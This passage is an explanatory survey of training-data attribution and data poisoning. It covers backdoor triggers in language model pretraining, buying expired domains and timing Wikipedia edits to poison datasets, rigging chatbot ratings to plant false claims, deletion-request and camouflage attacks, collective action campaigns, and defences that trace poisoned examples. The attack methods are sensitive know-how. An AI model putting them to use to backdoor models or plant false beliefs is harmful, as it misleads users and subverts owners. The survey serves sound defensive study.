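Infusion edited 100 stories and almost never changed the top prediction of a model with 8 million parameters. Part of the reason may be that it tried to change predictions the model had already learned. To make a model predict "cat" where it has learned to predict "bee", an attacker has to outweigh every story the model learned about bees from. By contrast, a few hundred documents can determine what follows a rare trigger phrase, because the phrase appears almost nowhere else in the data.

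Souly and colleagues' evidence also has gaps. They tested only a few simple behaviours, and more complicated ones might need more poisoned documents. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and they didn't test whether any pretraining backdoor would survive the training that produces an assistant. But their poisoned documents worked after a complete pretraining run, while Infusion's edits to text have been tested over only 1,000 training steps.

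### Stealth, fewer edits or finer targeting

Attribution has not yet let attackers make fewer edits than explicit poisoning requires. On photographs, 100 mislabeled copies of the test image had more effect than 100 influence-guided alterations. Attribution does help someone who has to work with existing records and can change only a fixed number of them. In the fine-tuning experiments, rewriting influential examples usually had more effect than rewriting the same number of randomly chosen ones.

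Rosser and colleagues emphasise the advantage of stealth, arguing that edits without any sign of the target behaviour could get past filters that look for toxic text or gibberish. Infusion's altered photographs would probably pass a visual check, but its altered story about the bird cage probably wouldn't get past a gibberish filter, since a language model would assign much of it a very low probability. Souly and colleagues point to a more promising approach by Bouaziz and colleagues, who used gradients to make a language model learn responses to particular prompts without including those prompts in the training data.

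The case for finer targeting is stronger. In the abstention experiments, rewriting influential examples mostly affected the two kinds of question used for the ranking, while rewriting random examples had a relatively broader effect. Backdoors can also be precise, and those that Souly and colleagues planted seldom responded to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. But a backdoor works only when the trigger is in the prompt. An attacker who wants to change the answer to an ordinary question without a trigger has to compete with all the other training data that bears on the question. The influence-guided edits that changed such answers most reliably in language models were the rewritten responses, which still relied on explicit examples that the researchers placed using influence scores.

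## How outsiders can change training data

Apart from fake ratings, most of the attacks described so far assume that the attacker can delete, relabel or rewrite any training example. Such an attacker is an insider, such as an engineer who maintains the dataset, or someone using an insider's stolen account. An insider may also be able to run attribution on the real model instead of a surrogate. Outsiders can often add examples, but knowing that an existing example is influential seldom lets them change it.

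### Web pages that change after indexing

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider could get altered data into a large training set, a step most poisoning researchers take for granted. One way is to change the images that a dataset links to. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, maintainers of image datasets often publish only each image's web address and caption, and users download the images themselves. If an image changes after the maintainers compile the list, later users get the new version.

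The owner of a web page can change it at any time. If the owner lets the domain expire, someone else can buy it and take over the page. In LAION-400M, a list of 408 million captioned images, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. Carlini and colleagues calculated that \$60 a year would buy enough domains to control 0.01% of the images, or about 40,000. For another list, COYO-700M, \$1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.1% of the images on the day it came out, because compiling the list had taken nearly a year and some domains had already expired.

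To find out whether people still downloaded ten image datasets, researchers bought six domains that each dataset linked to and logged the requests, without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also checked two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images, but found no sign of a real attack.

They then tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, and training a model that matches images with text. The model misclassified the chosen image as intended in 60% of attempts. Attacks meant to make an explicit-content filter flag a chosen image worked more than 90% of the time.

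An attacker who buys domains can't edit the captions, so Carlini and colleagues searched the images they could afford to control for captions that suited their target. An attack guided by attribution would instead start with an influential image and look for a way to change it. If influential images are no more likely than others to be on expired domains, an influential image in LAION-400M would be on one less than 1% of the time. With a list of 100 influential images, an attacker would have about an even chance of finding at least one on an expired domain, but changing one image among 408 million would probably achieve little.

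After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began publishing a digital fingerprint of each image, which lets users reject any image that has changed. The researchers also added this check to the most popular download tool. The check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of 2.9 million images still online from a 2018 collection, only 1.1 million exactly matched the originals.

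### Timed edits to Wikipedia

Anyone can try to edit a Wikipedia article, so an attacker can use edits to target a particular influential example. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but developers train models on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes at regular intervals. A false edit that is live when the snapshot captures the article stays in that snapshot even after a volunteer reverts it.

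Carlini and colleagues used records of past edits and reversions to estimate how often a well-timed malicious edit would get into a Wikipedia snapshot, but made no edits themselves. Their cautious estimate was 6.5% for the English Wikipedia. It was higher for most of the other languages they studied, reaching 25.3% for one.

Carlini and colleagues calculated these figures without accounting for bans and limits on how fast one person can edit, so they don't expect anyone to poison 6.5% of the encyclopedia. Those limits matter less to an attacker targeting one article, who would have about a one in fifteen chance of success with a single edit and could try again. The researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted moderators correct it. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the paper does not report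 a change in how Wikipedia makes its snapshots.

### Labels and user feedback

Crowd workers can mislabel existing examples, but only those the owner assigns to them. In experiments by Yang, Xu and Yu, reversing a hate-speech prediction meant relabelling about 49 particular posts out of 9,632 on average. A worker who labelled a random tenth of the posts would see about five of those 49. Workers usually finish labelling before the model exists, so they couldn't consult its attributions, though those of an earlier model might help.

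Some workers compare two responses from a language model and choose the better one, and developers train the model to write more like the chosen responses. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an attack called RankPoison, in which a malicious worker picks the worse response. But poisoned comparisons don't always change what a model writes. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), an attack poisoned 10% of the comparisons to make two models express negative views of AI. It worked 30% of the time on one model and 7% on the other.

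Users of a chatbot can influence its training by rating its responses, if the provider trains on the ratings. They can't edit other people's ratings or write the responses they rate, but *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get the model to produce a false statement they have chosen. An attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and the false one, and gives a positive rating when it produces the false one. The attacker can also include the target question in the prompt, so that the model learns to connect the false statement with that question.

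Hillel and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They used 2,000 training examples, 10% of which came from the attacker. Some of the false statements described an invented animal called a wag as real. In multiple-choice tests, the model chose the false claim 65% of the time, up from 5% before the attack.

The attacker had to supply far more of the data to make the model give false answers to open-ended questions about the animal or financial news. In one run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of its answers were false. But 200 poisoned examples were enough to make the model write code with a known security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows than to teach it something that contradicts its knowledge. This agrees with what Rosser and colleagues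 found when they tried to change a model's ciphers.

The attack reportedly also works with DPO, a training method that uses pairs of responses instead of single ratings. The effect was much weaker, at 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. The experiments covered only open models, so a commercial provider's safeguards might stop the attack.

At most, this attacker could use attribution to help choose what kinds of prompt to use, much as Fang and colleagues used it to help design fake users for recommender systems.

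### Asking for data to be removed

Deletion requests give outsiders a lawful way to remove existing examples. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's privacy law let people ask organisations to delete their personal data. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) cites official guidance and a US settlement as suggesting that the duty to delete may extend to models trained on the data. A provider can retrain the model without the deleted examples, or use machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on them.

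The student with the cyclist essay has no right to have someone else's memoir essay removed, but the person who wrote it does, and that person might be the student's friend.

*Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who can request the deletion of some genuine training examples and wants a particular test input to get a particular wrong label. The attacker gives each of these examples $z_p$ a weight $\omega_p$ between 0 (keep) and 1 (delete), adjusts the weights to move the prediction toward that label, and requests the deletion of examples with weights of at least 0.5.

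To predict the result of a request, the attacker needs to know how the provider will unlearn the examples. One method changes the parameters in a single step, which in the notation used earlier is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\sum_p \omega_p\,\nabla L(z_p,\hat\theta).$$

The provider's update is the influence formula for deletion, summed over the chosen examples. An attacker with the same model and data could therefore calculate its effect exactly. The errors that make influence functions poor at predicting the results of retraining wouldn't matter, because the provider would not be retraining.

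The table shows how often the attack produced the intended wrong label. The diabetes data come from a health survey with 70,692 responses. Four of the five unlearning methods adjust the existing model. The fifth, SISA, splits the data among several smaller models and retrains only those that used the deleted examples.

| Data | Unlearning method | Random deletions (%) | Chosen deletions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
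| CIFAR-10 | Adjusting the model (four methods) | 4–10 | 74–82 |
| CIFAR-10 | SISA | 13 | 67 |
| Diabetes survey | Adjusting the model (four methods) | 4–8 | 98–100 |
| Diabetes survey | SISA | 47 | 74 |

The choice of examples mattered. SISA was harder to attack on both datasets, as expected if the attack benefits from predictable updates, but most attempts against it still succeeded.

Attackers didn't always need the real model to choose which data to delete, since deletions chosen using a different type of image network still caused some misclassification in 68% to 100% of cases. However, they needed the right to delete enough data. In a test that varied the number of deletions, Zhao and colleagues removed 1% to 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data, or about 500 to 2,500 images. Few individuals have contributed that much to a large dataset, so an attacker would usually need accomplices or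 many accounts.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a staged attack on a stream of 300 requests to add, delete or modify data. The attacker gradually moves the model towards a chosen target by changing selected requests as they arrive, for instance by turning a deletion into a small alteration. The attacker owns no training data but must be able to tamper with other people's requests, which an ordinary requester can't do. The researchers measured how close the model's parameters came to the target, not how many predictions flipped.

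Requests to delete data can also change a model when the people making them mean no harm. When Zhao and colleagues randomly deleted records of white people from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the model treated black and white people less equally.

### Planting data in order to delete it

An attacker can also exploit deletion requests by contributing poisoned examples along with camouflage examples that cancel their effect. The first model trains on both sets and behaves normally. The attacker then asks the provider to delete the camouflage, and the next model trains on the poison without it.

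A simple classifier shows how the cancelling works. Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the model's score for an input is $f(x,\theta)$, and the loss is $-yf(x,\theta)$. For each poisoned example, the attacker adds a copy with the opposite label. Together the two contribute

$$-yf(x,\theta)+yf(x,\theta)=0,$$

so they have no effect on training. Deleting the copy leaves the poison with its full effect.

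An owner could easily find identical images with opposite labels, so Di and colleagues also developed a subtler version with correct labels. It slightly changes the pixels of both the poison and the camouflage images. The changes to the poison make its training gradient point in nearly the same direction as the gradient that would teach the model the wrong label for the target image. The changes to the camouflage make its gradient nearly match the one that would teach the right label.

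The first test used a simple classifier that sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and machines. The attack used about 100 poisoned images and 200 camouflage images, with no pixel changed by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The camouflage hid the poison's effect in 70% of runs. After the camouflage images were removed, the prediction for the target flipped in every run. Accuracy stayed at about 81.6% throughout.

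The camouflage worked at least 70% of the time on four neural network designs and about 30% of the time on two others. On two collections of larger photographs, the attacker altered about 13% of the training set, and the full attack worked in fewer than half the trials. Di and colleagues argue that an attacker could overcome low success rates by rehearsing several attacks and using one that worked. This would help only if an attack that worked in rehearsal also tended to work in the provider's own training runs.

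The attacker in these experiments knows the target image and the model's design, and can calculate gradients on a similar trained model. Di and colleagues report that the attack also worked on models with other designs. *ReVeil* (2025) describes a related attack that plants a backdoor without access to the provider's model. The attacker only needs to contribute data and later ask the provider to remove some of it.

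### Checking a request without refusing it

A provider can confirm that requesters contributed the data they want removed, and delete its own copy instead of accepting one from them. In *zkUnlearner* (2025), for example, requesters identify records in a dataset that they committed to earlier. For language models, *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes that requesters supply only a name or similar identifier and the provider works out what to remove, so requesters cannot submit crafted text. The provider might then remove too little. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) argues that people need ways to verify deletion because providers may not be honest.

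Proof of ownership would not stop the camouflage attack, since the attacker did contribute the images. The harm comes from the poison left behind, so the provider can grant the deletion request, test the new model on important inputs before releasing it, and examine the requester's remaining contributions. An attacker could make the poison harder to find among those contributions by submitting it from a separate account.

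Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2023) propose detecting malicious deletion requests by their gradient influence on the model after unlearning. But a highly influential request isn't necessarily malicious. In Koh and Liang's hospital data, any of the four children could have changed predictions for other children by asking to have their own records removed. A high score would justify more testing, but not a refusal. Screening for suspicious examples may also miss an attack. In *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024), none of the passive detectors tested could identify the ordinary-looking data behind harmful requests.

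### The delay before retraining

Collecting the changed data, training a new model and deploying it all take time, which gives defenders a chance to find the edit. Carlini and colleagues estimated that holding English Wikipedia snapshots for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Waiting would do little against changes too subtle for a moderator to recognise as malicious.

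The training data may also change in the meantime, which makes the attacker's estimates stale. In the four-point model used earlier, with positive labels at $x=3$ and $x=2$ and two negative ones at $x=1$, relabelling the point at $x=2$ flips the prediction. Suppose the owner adds another positive example at $x=2$ before retraining. With the same edit, the weight is now

$$w=\frac{3-2-1-1+2}{9+4+1+1+4}=\frac{1}{19},$$

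which is positive, so the edit no longer works. Relabelling the point at $x=3$ would still have flipped the prediction, but the attacker had no way to know in advance which edit would survive.

New data offer less protection against attackers who plant many explicit examples of what they want. Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones, and the model still chose false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice tests, up from 34% before the attack.

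Deletion requests can leave defenders much less time, because providers are legally expected to act on them reasonably quickly. If the provider adjusts its current model instead of retraining, the attacker's estimates may also still be accurate, since they describe the model being adjusted. The camouflage attack also lets the attacker choose when to act, for example just before an election. A provider could limit that control by processing requests in batches at unannounced times within the legal deadline.

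## Who gains and who loses when people can change predictions

Someone who wants to change a prediction may only want to correct a mistake. Contestability is people's ability to challenge automated decisions that affect them, and some researchers hope that training-data attribution will give them evidence to do so. The same evidence can also help one person gain at other people's expense.

### The case for letting people contest decisions

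Kluttz, Vaccaro and colleagues (2019), in *Contestability in Algorithmic Systems*, argue that designing systems so that people can contest their decisions helps reveal the values built into them, fit them to the setting where they are used, and make them legitimate to the people they judge. Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, argues that designers have to plan for challenges at every stage of a system's life instead of adding an appeals process at the end. Data protection laws already let people ask for a human to step in, but Almada points out that people may lack the information they need to use that right. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) similarly concludes from a court case over EVAAS, a system for rating teachers, that people need enough information about a decision to challenge it meaningfully.

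A mislabelled training example is unusually concrete evidence. A student who says that the grader is unfair has little to support the claim unless they can point to a specific error, such as a badly graded training essay, which a teacher can check in minutes.

Attribution can also expose a bias that nobody could see from their own case. Yang, Xu and Yu gave each borrower in their loan data a made-up tag, X or Y, and relabelled as defaulters 90% of the creditworthy borrowers tagged X. They trained a model on this data and, for each of its mistakes, searched for the smallest set of training labels that would have to change to flip the prediction. For misclassified borrowers tagged X, an average of 60% of the set came from the falsified records, compared with 23% for those tagged Y. If the tags were evenly spread, the falsified records made up about 18% of the training data, so the sets for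 tag X contained over three times as many as chance would predict. This is much stronger evidence than the method gave when the wrong labels were scattered at random through the loan data.

Yang, Jain and Wallace consider the objection that an organisation shouldn't use a classifier for decisions that people would need to contest. They have some sympathy with it, but think the ability to contest decisions is still useful when less is at stake.

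### What European law grants

European law gives people rights over decisions and data that concern them, but no general right to change the data behind a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When an exception based on a contract or consent applies, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. The human's involvement must be more than a formality. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) recommends judging a reviewer's involvement by factors such as authority, competence and independence.

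The right to rectification, in Article 16, lets people correct inaccurate personal data about themselves. As with deletion, only the memoir essay's author could ask to change it. A grade is also harder to prove inaccurate than a date of birth. Article 16 doesn't mention retraining a model after correcting a record.

The EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, this right covers decisions that rely on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, have legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the affected person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes systems that evaluate what students have learned, so a student could ask a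 school in the EU about its essay grader. The school could probably answer without identifying any training essays, and Article 86 would not require it to change the grade.

The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes this to mean that the right matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation.

It is also unclear when people can start to use Article 86. The original start date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that an amending law postponed the main rules for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, so the delay may not cover it. But the postponed sections include the one on which systems count as high-risk, and the Article 86 right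 depends on that classification.

### What a successful challenge can cost other people

Retraining changes the model for everyone. Suppose a data edit changes the parameters of a logistic regression by $\Delta\theta$. A person with features $v$ then sees their score, before its conversion to a probability, change by

$$\Delta s = v^{\top}\Delta\theta.$$

Whoever makes the edit chooses it to change one person's score, but the same parameter change $\Delta\theta$ applies to everyone, so anyone close to the threshold may get a different decision. In the four-point model used earlier, relabelling the point at $x=3$ reverses the prediction for every input except zero. A real classifier has many more features, so an edit should change a smaller share of predictions, but neither of Yang's papers reports how many other predictions changed.

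If the edit corrects a mistake, most of its side effects should be improvements. But an influential example may be correct. Yang, Jain and Wallace caution that their method finds influential examples whether or not they contain errors, and that a person has to judge whether they are accurate and relevant. In Koh and Liang's hospital data, for instance, a doubtful prediction for one child could depend on another child's accurate record, and deleting that record would leave the model with even fewer children to learn from.

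Finding a small set of influential examples is also weak evidence that the original decision was wrong. Relabelling could reverse most of the hate-speech classifier's correct predictions, so people with bad cases could often find such a set too. Even if the set contains a wrong label, the decision may still be right, since the memoir essay might deserve an A while the cyclist essay doesn't. The wrong label is a flaw in how the grade was produced and a good reason to look at the cyclist essay again, but only reading that essay can show what grade it deserves.

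Some people are also better able than others to challenge a prediction. Anyone appealing has to know that they can, get hold of the attribution result and explain why an example shouldn't count, and many would need help from a lawyer or charity worker. Almada warns that human intervention can introduce its own biases. For instance, a reviewer might give more weight to a polished technical argument than to an equally justified plain complaint.

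### Overturning one decision or retraining the model

A school can change the student's grade without changing the model or its training data. *Designing for Contestation* notes that it may not be appropriate for the person affected to deal with the algorithmic system at all, because the aim is to let them appeal. The student would use the memoir essay as evidence, and a teacher would regrade the cyclist essay.

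That answers two of the objections fairly well. Nobody else's grade changes unless the school awards a fixed number of As, in which case raising one student's grade still lowers another's. Accurate training examples also stay in the data. The teacher can agree that an essay about a memoir is a poor guide to one about a cyclist without deciding to remove the memoir essay.

Regrading only the appealed essay, however, makes the third objection worse. If the memoir essay is mislabeled, it may also be lowering the grades of students who never appealed, and regrading one essay doesn't help them. Correcting the label and retraining would also help students who lack the time or money to complain.

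When a student appeals, the school could therefore decide the grade and the training label separately. The teacher would read the essay and decide the grade, and whoever maintains the data would change the label only if it was wrong, regardless of who had complained. After retraining, the school would compare old and new grades and have someone review those that had changed. An appeal would then not let anyone change the training data directly, although a dishonest appellant could still try to talk the school into a bad correction.

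One compromise is to regrade only the cyclist essay with a model retrained without the memoir essay, and keep the old model for everyone else. This leaves other students' grades unchanged, but it would hold similar essays to different standards, and each student could ask for whichever deletion suited them best.

Reviewing contested decisions individually could be too much work for a team of people, according to an article in Pursuit, a University of Melbourne publication. Attribution might reduce the work by pointing reviewers to the training examples that influenced a decision, but it would also give many more people grounds to appeal.

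### Wikipedia edits and language models

People can also try to change predictions openly, without asking a model's owner for anything. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians (PAW) are a loose group of volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to Wikipedia articles about restaurants, supermarkets, politicians and other subjects. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 of these edits across 115 articles and concluded that the campaign measurably affects how language models handle animal welfare. They disclose ties to animal welfare research organisations, and Gnauck's listed affiliation is PAW.

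Their first test used TrackStar, an attribution method that compares the training gradient of a document with the gradient of a question. They took 36 passages edited by PAW from 31 of the articles and paired each with a passage from the same article on another topic, such as the company's history. They ranked all 72 passages for each question using the open model Llama 3.1 8B. PAW's passages filled 68% of the top five places for 80 questions about animal welfare, and 52% for 90 other questions about the same companies and people. Chance would give 50%.

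This shows that the model connects passages on animal welfare with questions on the same topic, which it might do even if it had never trained on those passages. It is therefore better evidence that the passages are relevant to the questions than that they influenced the model.

In the second test, Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model, on text from 118 of the edits and 118 random Wikipedia passages. They did this five times, with the documents in a different order each time, and measured each document's influence with MAGIC, a method that follows its effect through every training step. For the animal welfare questions, the ten most influential documents were all PAW edits in all five runs. For the other questions, four to six of the top ten were PAW edits. On average, removing a PAW edit would raise the model's loss on the animal welfare questions by only about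 0.003 more than removing a random passage would.

The paper tested these estimates by leaving out five subsets of the documents in each of ten runs, and MAGIC ranked the effects perfectly every time. The paper gives each of these results a p-value below $10^{-23}$, but five subsets can't support a value that small, because a random ordering of five items is correct once in 120 tries. Ten perfect runs are still good evidence that MAGIC's estimates were sound for this small training set.

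In the third test, Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the smaller model on the PAW text and another on the random passages. They compared the copies by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. On animal welfare text, the PAW-trained copy scored 8.4, the other copy 12.4 and the original model 11.9. In the abstract, they call this text "held-out", meaning that the model hadn't trained on it, but in the body of the paper they describe testing the copies on the same two sets of passages used to train them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from memorisation.

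The comparison with random passages also can't show that PAW's contribution helped more than other writing about animal welfare would have, because almost any text on the subject should help a model predict similar text. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they would need passages on animal welfare by other writers to test this, and that they measured prediction quality, not what a chatbot says in conversation.

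The paper's boldest claim, which Brazilek and colleagues didn't test, is that PAW's edits have already shaped the leading commercial models. They argue that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in a much larger model, because developers give Wikipedia extra weight and train on it several times. But that estimate starts from a model trained on about a trillion tokens, whereas they measured the effects after fine-tuning on a set in which half the documents were PAW's. If the 118 edits average 500 tokens each, they make up about four tokens per billion in a training set of 15 trillion, or about 35 with the extra weight the paper assumes. Poisoned documents made up about 1,600 tokens per billion in the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model.

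Brazilek and colleagues also argue that news reports and press releases reinforce the edits by repeating the same facts. That would strengthen the model's association between a supermarket and caged hens but weaken the case that the edits caused it, because the model could have learned the same facts from the news reports and press releases alone.

The attribution results may be more useful as advice to campaigners. The edits that most consistently ranked high contained specific, dated details, such as a restaurant group's commitment to phase out eggs from caged hens and a charity's criticism of the group's slow progress. Ratings and brief statements of a politician's position rarely ranked near the top. Campaigners could use such a ranking to decide what to write next, and the paper suggests that several hundred well-placed edits would have more influence.

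### How small can an organised group be?

Gig workers have a more direct reason to organise, because their visibility on a platform depends on its algorithms. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies groups whose members coordinate changes to their own data. In the simplest version, each member adds the same signal to their data, such as an unusual character in a résumé, and pairs it with the label the group wants. Once the platform retrains its model on this data, members can use the signal to get that label.

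Hardt and colleagues prove a bound on how large the group has to be. The group can be a tiny share of the population if the signal is very rare in everyone else's data, but it must be larger if the signal is common or if the other data containing it strongly favour a different label. The guarantee also weakens as the platform's classifier gets further from the best possible one. Hardt and colleagues corrected the details of this dependence in a 2024 revision.

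They tested the idea on résumés from a platform for freelancers, using 25,000 to train a language model that tags each résumé with up to ten computing skills. Group members inserted a small dash after every 20 words of their résumés and changed the résumés' labels to the target skill. Altering fewer than 125 résumés, or 0.5% of the training data, was enough to control the model's predictions for test résumés containing the dash.

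Workers can't always choose their own labels, so Hardt and colleagues also tried changing only the text of résumés that already had the target label. They had to change about 10% of the résumés with that label, or between 1% and 5% of the whole dataset, to get the model to include the target skill among its predictions, and the model still didn't reliably rank that skill first. Changing the text alone and changing both text and labels each worked better when the model was trained for longer, so longer training doesn't protect a platform.

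Recruiting even 125 people may be hard if others can benefit without joining. Suppose full success is worth 100 points to each member, joining takes away 10 points, and outsiders get half the benefit that members do. In Hardt and colleagues' model, a self-interested person joins only once the group is large enough to achieve 20% of full success. Everyone has a reason to join after that, but somebody has to persuade or pay the people who join earlier. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) connects this problem to older research on collective action and to data strikes, another way for users to put pressure on a platform through their data.

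A group can seek something other than an advantage for its own members. Hardt and colleagues describe one strategy for helping a vulnerable group get a better outcome and another for making a classifier ignore a sensitive feature. For the second, the acting group's members need to know how labels would be distributed without that feature, which they can estimate by pooling their data.

In the résumé experiment, though, the dash works whether or not the freelancer has the skill. Clients could hire the wrong person, and freelancers who never heard of the scheme could lose work. Other groups can use the same method. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) studies two groups that plant signals in the same résumé data, each with its own target label. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the theory to several groups and examines how the results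 depend on the groups' sizes and how well their goals align.

### When is a campaign poisoning?

Hardt and colleagues distinguish what they study from an attack because, they say, the members of a group are legitimately pursuing their own interests. Brazilek and colleagues also distinguish their work from an attack, stressing that PAW's edits are factual and follow Wikipedia's rules. But an accurate, well-meant edit can still count as poisoning if it works against the interests of a model's owner or users.

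A useful test is whether an edit would still make sense if no model trained on it. A sourced sentence about a supermarket's promises on eggs passes, because people read the article and other editors can check or remove the sentence. A dash after every 20 words of a résumé gives human readers no information and serves only to change the model, so the scheme is very close to a backdoor attack, however sympathetic the workers may be.

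Music fans who work together to reorder their playlists fall somewhere between ordinary users and attackers. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes such coordinated changes as a way to steer a recommender system, and contrasts this authentic data with the artificial data of a typical attack. The listeners and playlists are real, unlike the fake accounts that Fang and colleagues designed, but the fans choose the order for its effect on the system.

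Accurate edits can still mislead in bulk. If a group chose several hundred true statements because attribution showed that they changed a model's predictions, each could pass review while the model's overall description of a company became one-sided. Wikipedia's editors judge whether a statement belongs in an article, not how the group's edits together affect a language model. A meat company could run the same kind of campaign with accurate statements about jobs and prices, and could afford to pay people to write them. Anyone who defends PAW's method because it is open and factual has to accept the company's campaign too.

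Artists who use Nightshade, a tool for altering their own images, openly intend to damage models that train on those images. *Nightshade* (2023) calls the technique a poisoning attack and suggests it could encourage developers to negotiate licences for training data. Defenders of the tool can say that artists may do as they like with their own pictures and that a developer who wants clean copies can pay for them. But the damage also affects users of the image generator who had no say in how its developer obtained the pictures.

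## Tracing poisoned data with attribution, and how tracing can be fooled

A model's owner can use attribution too, tracing a suspicious prediction back to the training examples behind it. Suppose the student with the cyclist essay has friends submit fake training essays about cycling, all labelled A, and the next version of the grader gives the cyclist essay an A. If a teacher thinks the grade is wrong, the school can rank its training essays by how much each one raised the grade. If the fakes caused the A, they should be near the top.

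Tracing can only find data that is still in the training set. If the student had got the memoir essay deleted instead, ranking the remaining essays would not reveal the deletion, and the school would need a record of what it had removed. A high score shows only that an example affected a prediction, not that anyone tampered with the example.

### Why ordinary scores miss planted examples

In practice, attribution methods often rank planted examples low. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) showed this in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, using a test they made unrealistically easy. They trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 photographs, adding 150 handwritten zeros labelled as aeroplanes. Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while networks trained with them called every new zero an aeroplane,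 so the planted zeros were plainly responsible. Yet none of the four standard methods they tested, including influence functions and TracIn, consistently put zeros among the five most influential examples, and influence functions ranked frogs highest.

The zeros rank low because there are so many of them and they look alike. The network learns them quickly, and its loss on them ends up far lower than on many of the photographs, often by several orders of magnitude. A low loss means a small gradient, and therefore a low score. If the owner deleted one zero, the network would still learn the same thing from the other 149, so the low score is accurate for each zero alone, but it badly understates the effect of all 150 together.

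Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy, which they call renormalisation, divides each gradient by its length so that only its direction counts. In logistic regression, an example's gradient is proportional to $q$, the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Suppose a planted example has a $q$ of 0.001 and its gradient lines up closely with the test input's, with a cosine of 0.9. A clean but unusual example has a $q$ of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.1. If their features are equally large, taking the dot product with the test input's gradient gives them relative scores of 0.0009 and 0.05, so the clean example ranks far higher. With renormalisation, the scores become 0.9 and 0.1, and the planted example ranks higher.

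Their preferred method applies this correction to a version of TracIn. With $g_t(z)$ for the gradient of example $z$ at saved copy $t$ of the model, $\eta_t$ for the learning rate and $b$ for the number of examples in each training batch, the score is

$$\text{GAS}(z,z_{\text{test}})=\sum_t \frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\frac{g_t(z)^{\top}g_t(z_{\text{test}})}{\lVert g_t(z)\rVert\,\lVert g_t(z_{\text{test}})\rVert}.$$

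GAS stands for gradient aggregated similarity. Using copies of the network from throughout training helps because the earliest copies had not yet learned the planted examples. In the test with the zeros, renormalisation improved all four standard methods, by up to 25 times on a measure of how highly the zeros ranked.

A single planted example can escape notice because influence functions underestimate its effect. Rubinstein and Hopkins trained a classifier to tell trucks from cars, using 9,600 images with 2,048 features each, and added a wrongly labelled copy of a test image to the training data. Ordinary influence functions tended to underestimate how much removing the copy would change the prediction for that test image. With so many features, one image can be almost the only example that constrains the model in some direction, which gives it high leverage. The rescaled influence function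 corrects for this by dividing the ordinary estimate by one minus the leverage, so the estimate for an example with a leverage of 0.8 becomes five times as large. The rescaled estimates were much closer to the true effects.

The experiment measured the accuracy of the estimates, not how often an owner would catch the poison, and Rubinstein and Hopkins don't expect their method to be a secure general defence. In a linear or logistic model, the leverages of identical examples can't add up to more than 1, so each of 150 copies has a leverage of at most 1/150, and rescaling raises its score by less than 1%. An attacker could therefore evade the method by planting near-copies, which also got past outlier filters on spam data. Renormalisation should cope with both cases, because the gradient of a mislabelled copy points the same way as the test image's, however many copies there are. It doesn't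 estimate how far the prediction would move, but an owner looking for poisoned examples mainly needs the ranking.

### Finding the target as well as the poison

A model's owner may not know which predictions someone has attacked. Hammoudeh and Lowd look for these predictions by assuming that the attacker can add only a few training examples, so each one must strongly influence the target. Most predictions depend weakly on many examples and strongly on very few, so a prediction that depends strongly on unusually many examples is suspicious.

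For each test input, the method turns every training example's influence $v_i$ into an anomaly score,

$$\sigma_i=\frac{v_i-\operatorname{median}(v)}{Q},$$

where $Q$ measures the spread of the influences in a way that a few extreme values can't distort. It then ranks the test inputs by, say, their tenth-highest anomaly score, so one freak example isn't enough to raise the alarm. Once the owner has picked a likely target, the method removes the training examples with the highest anomaly scores and retrains the model, repeating both steps until the target's prediction changes.

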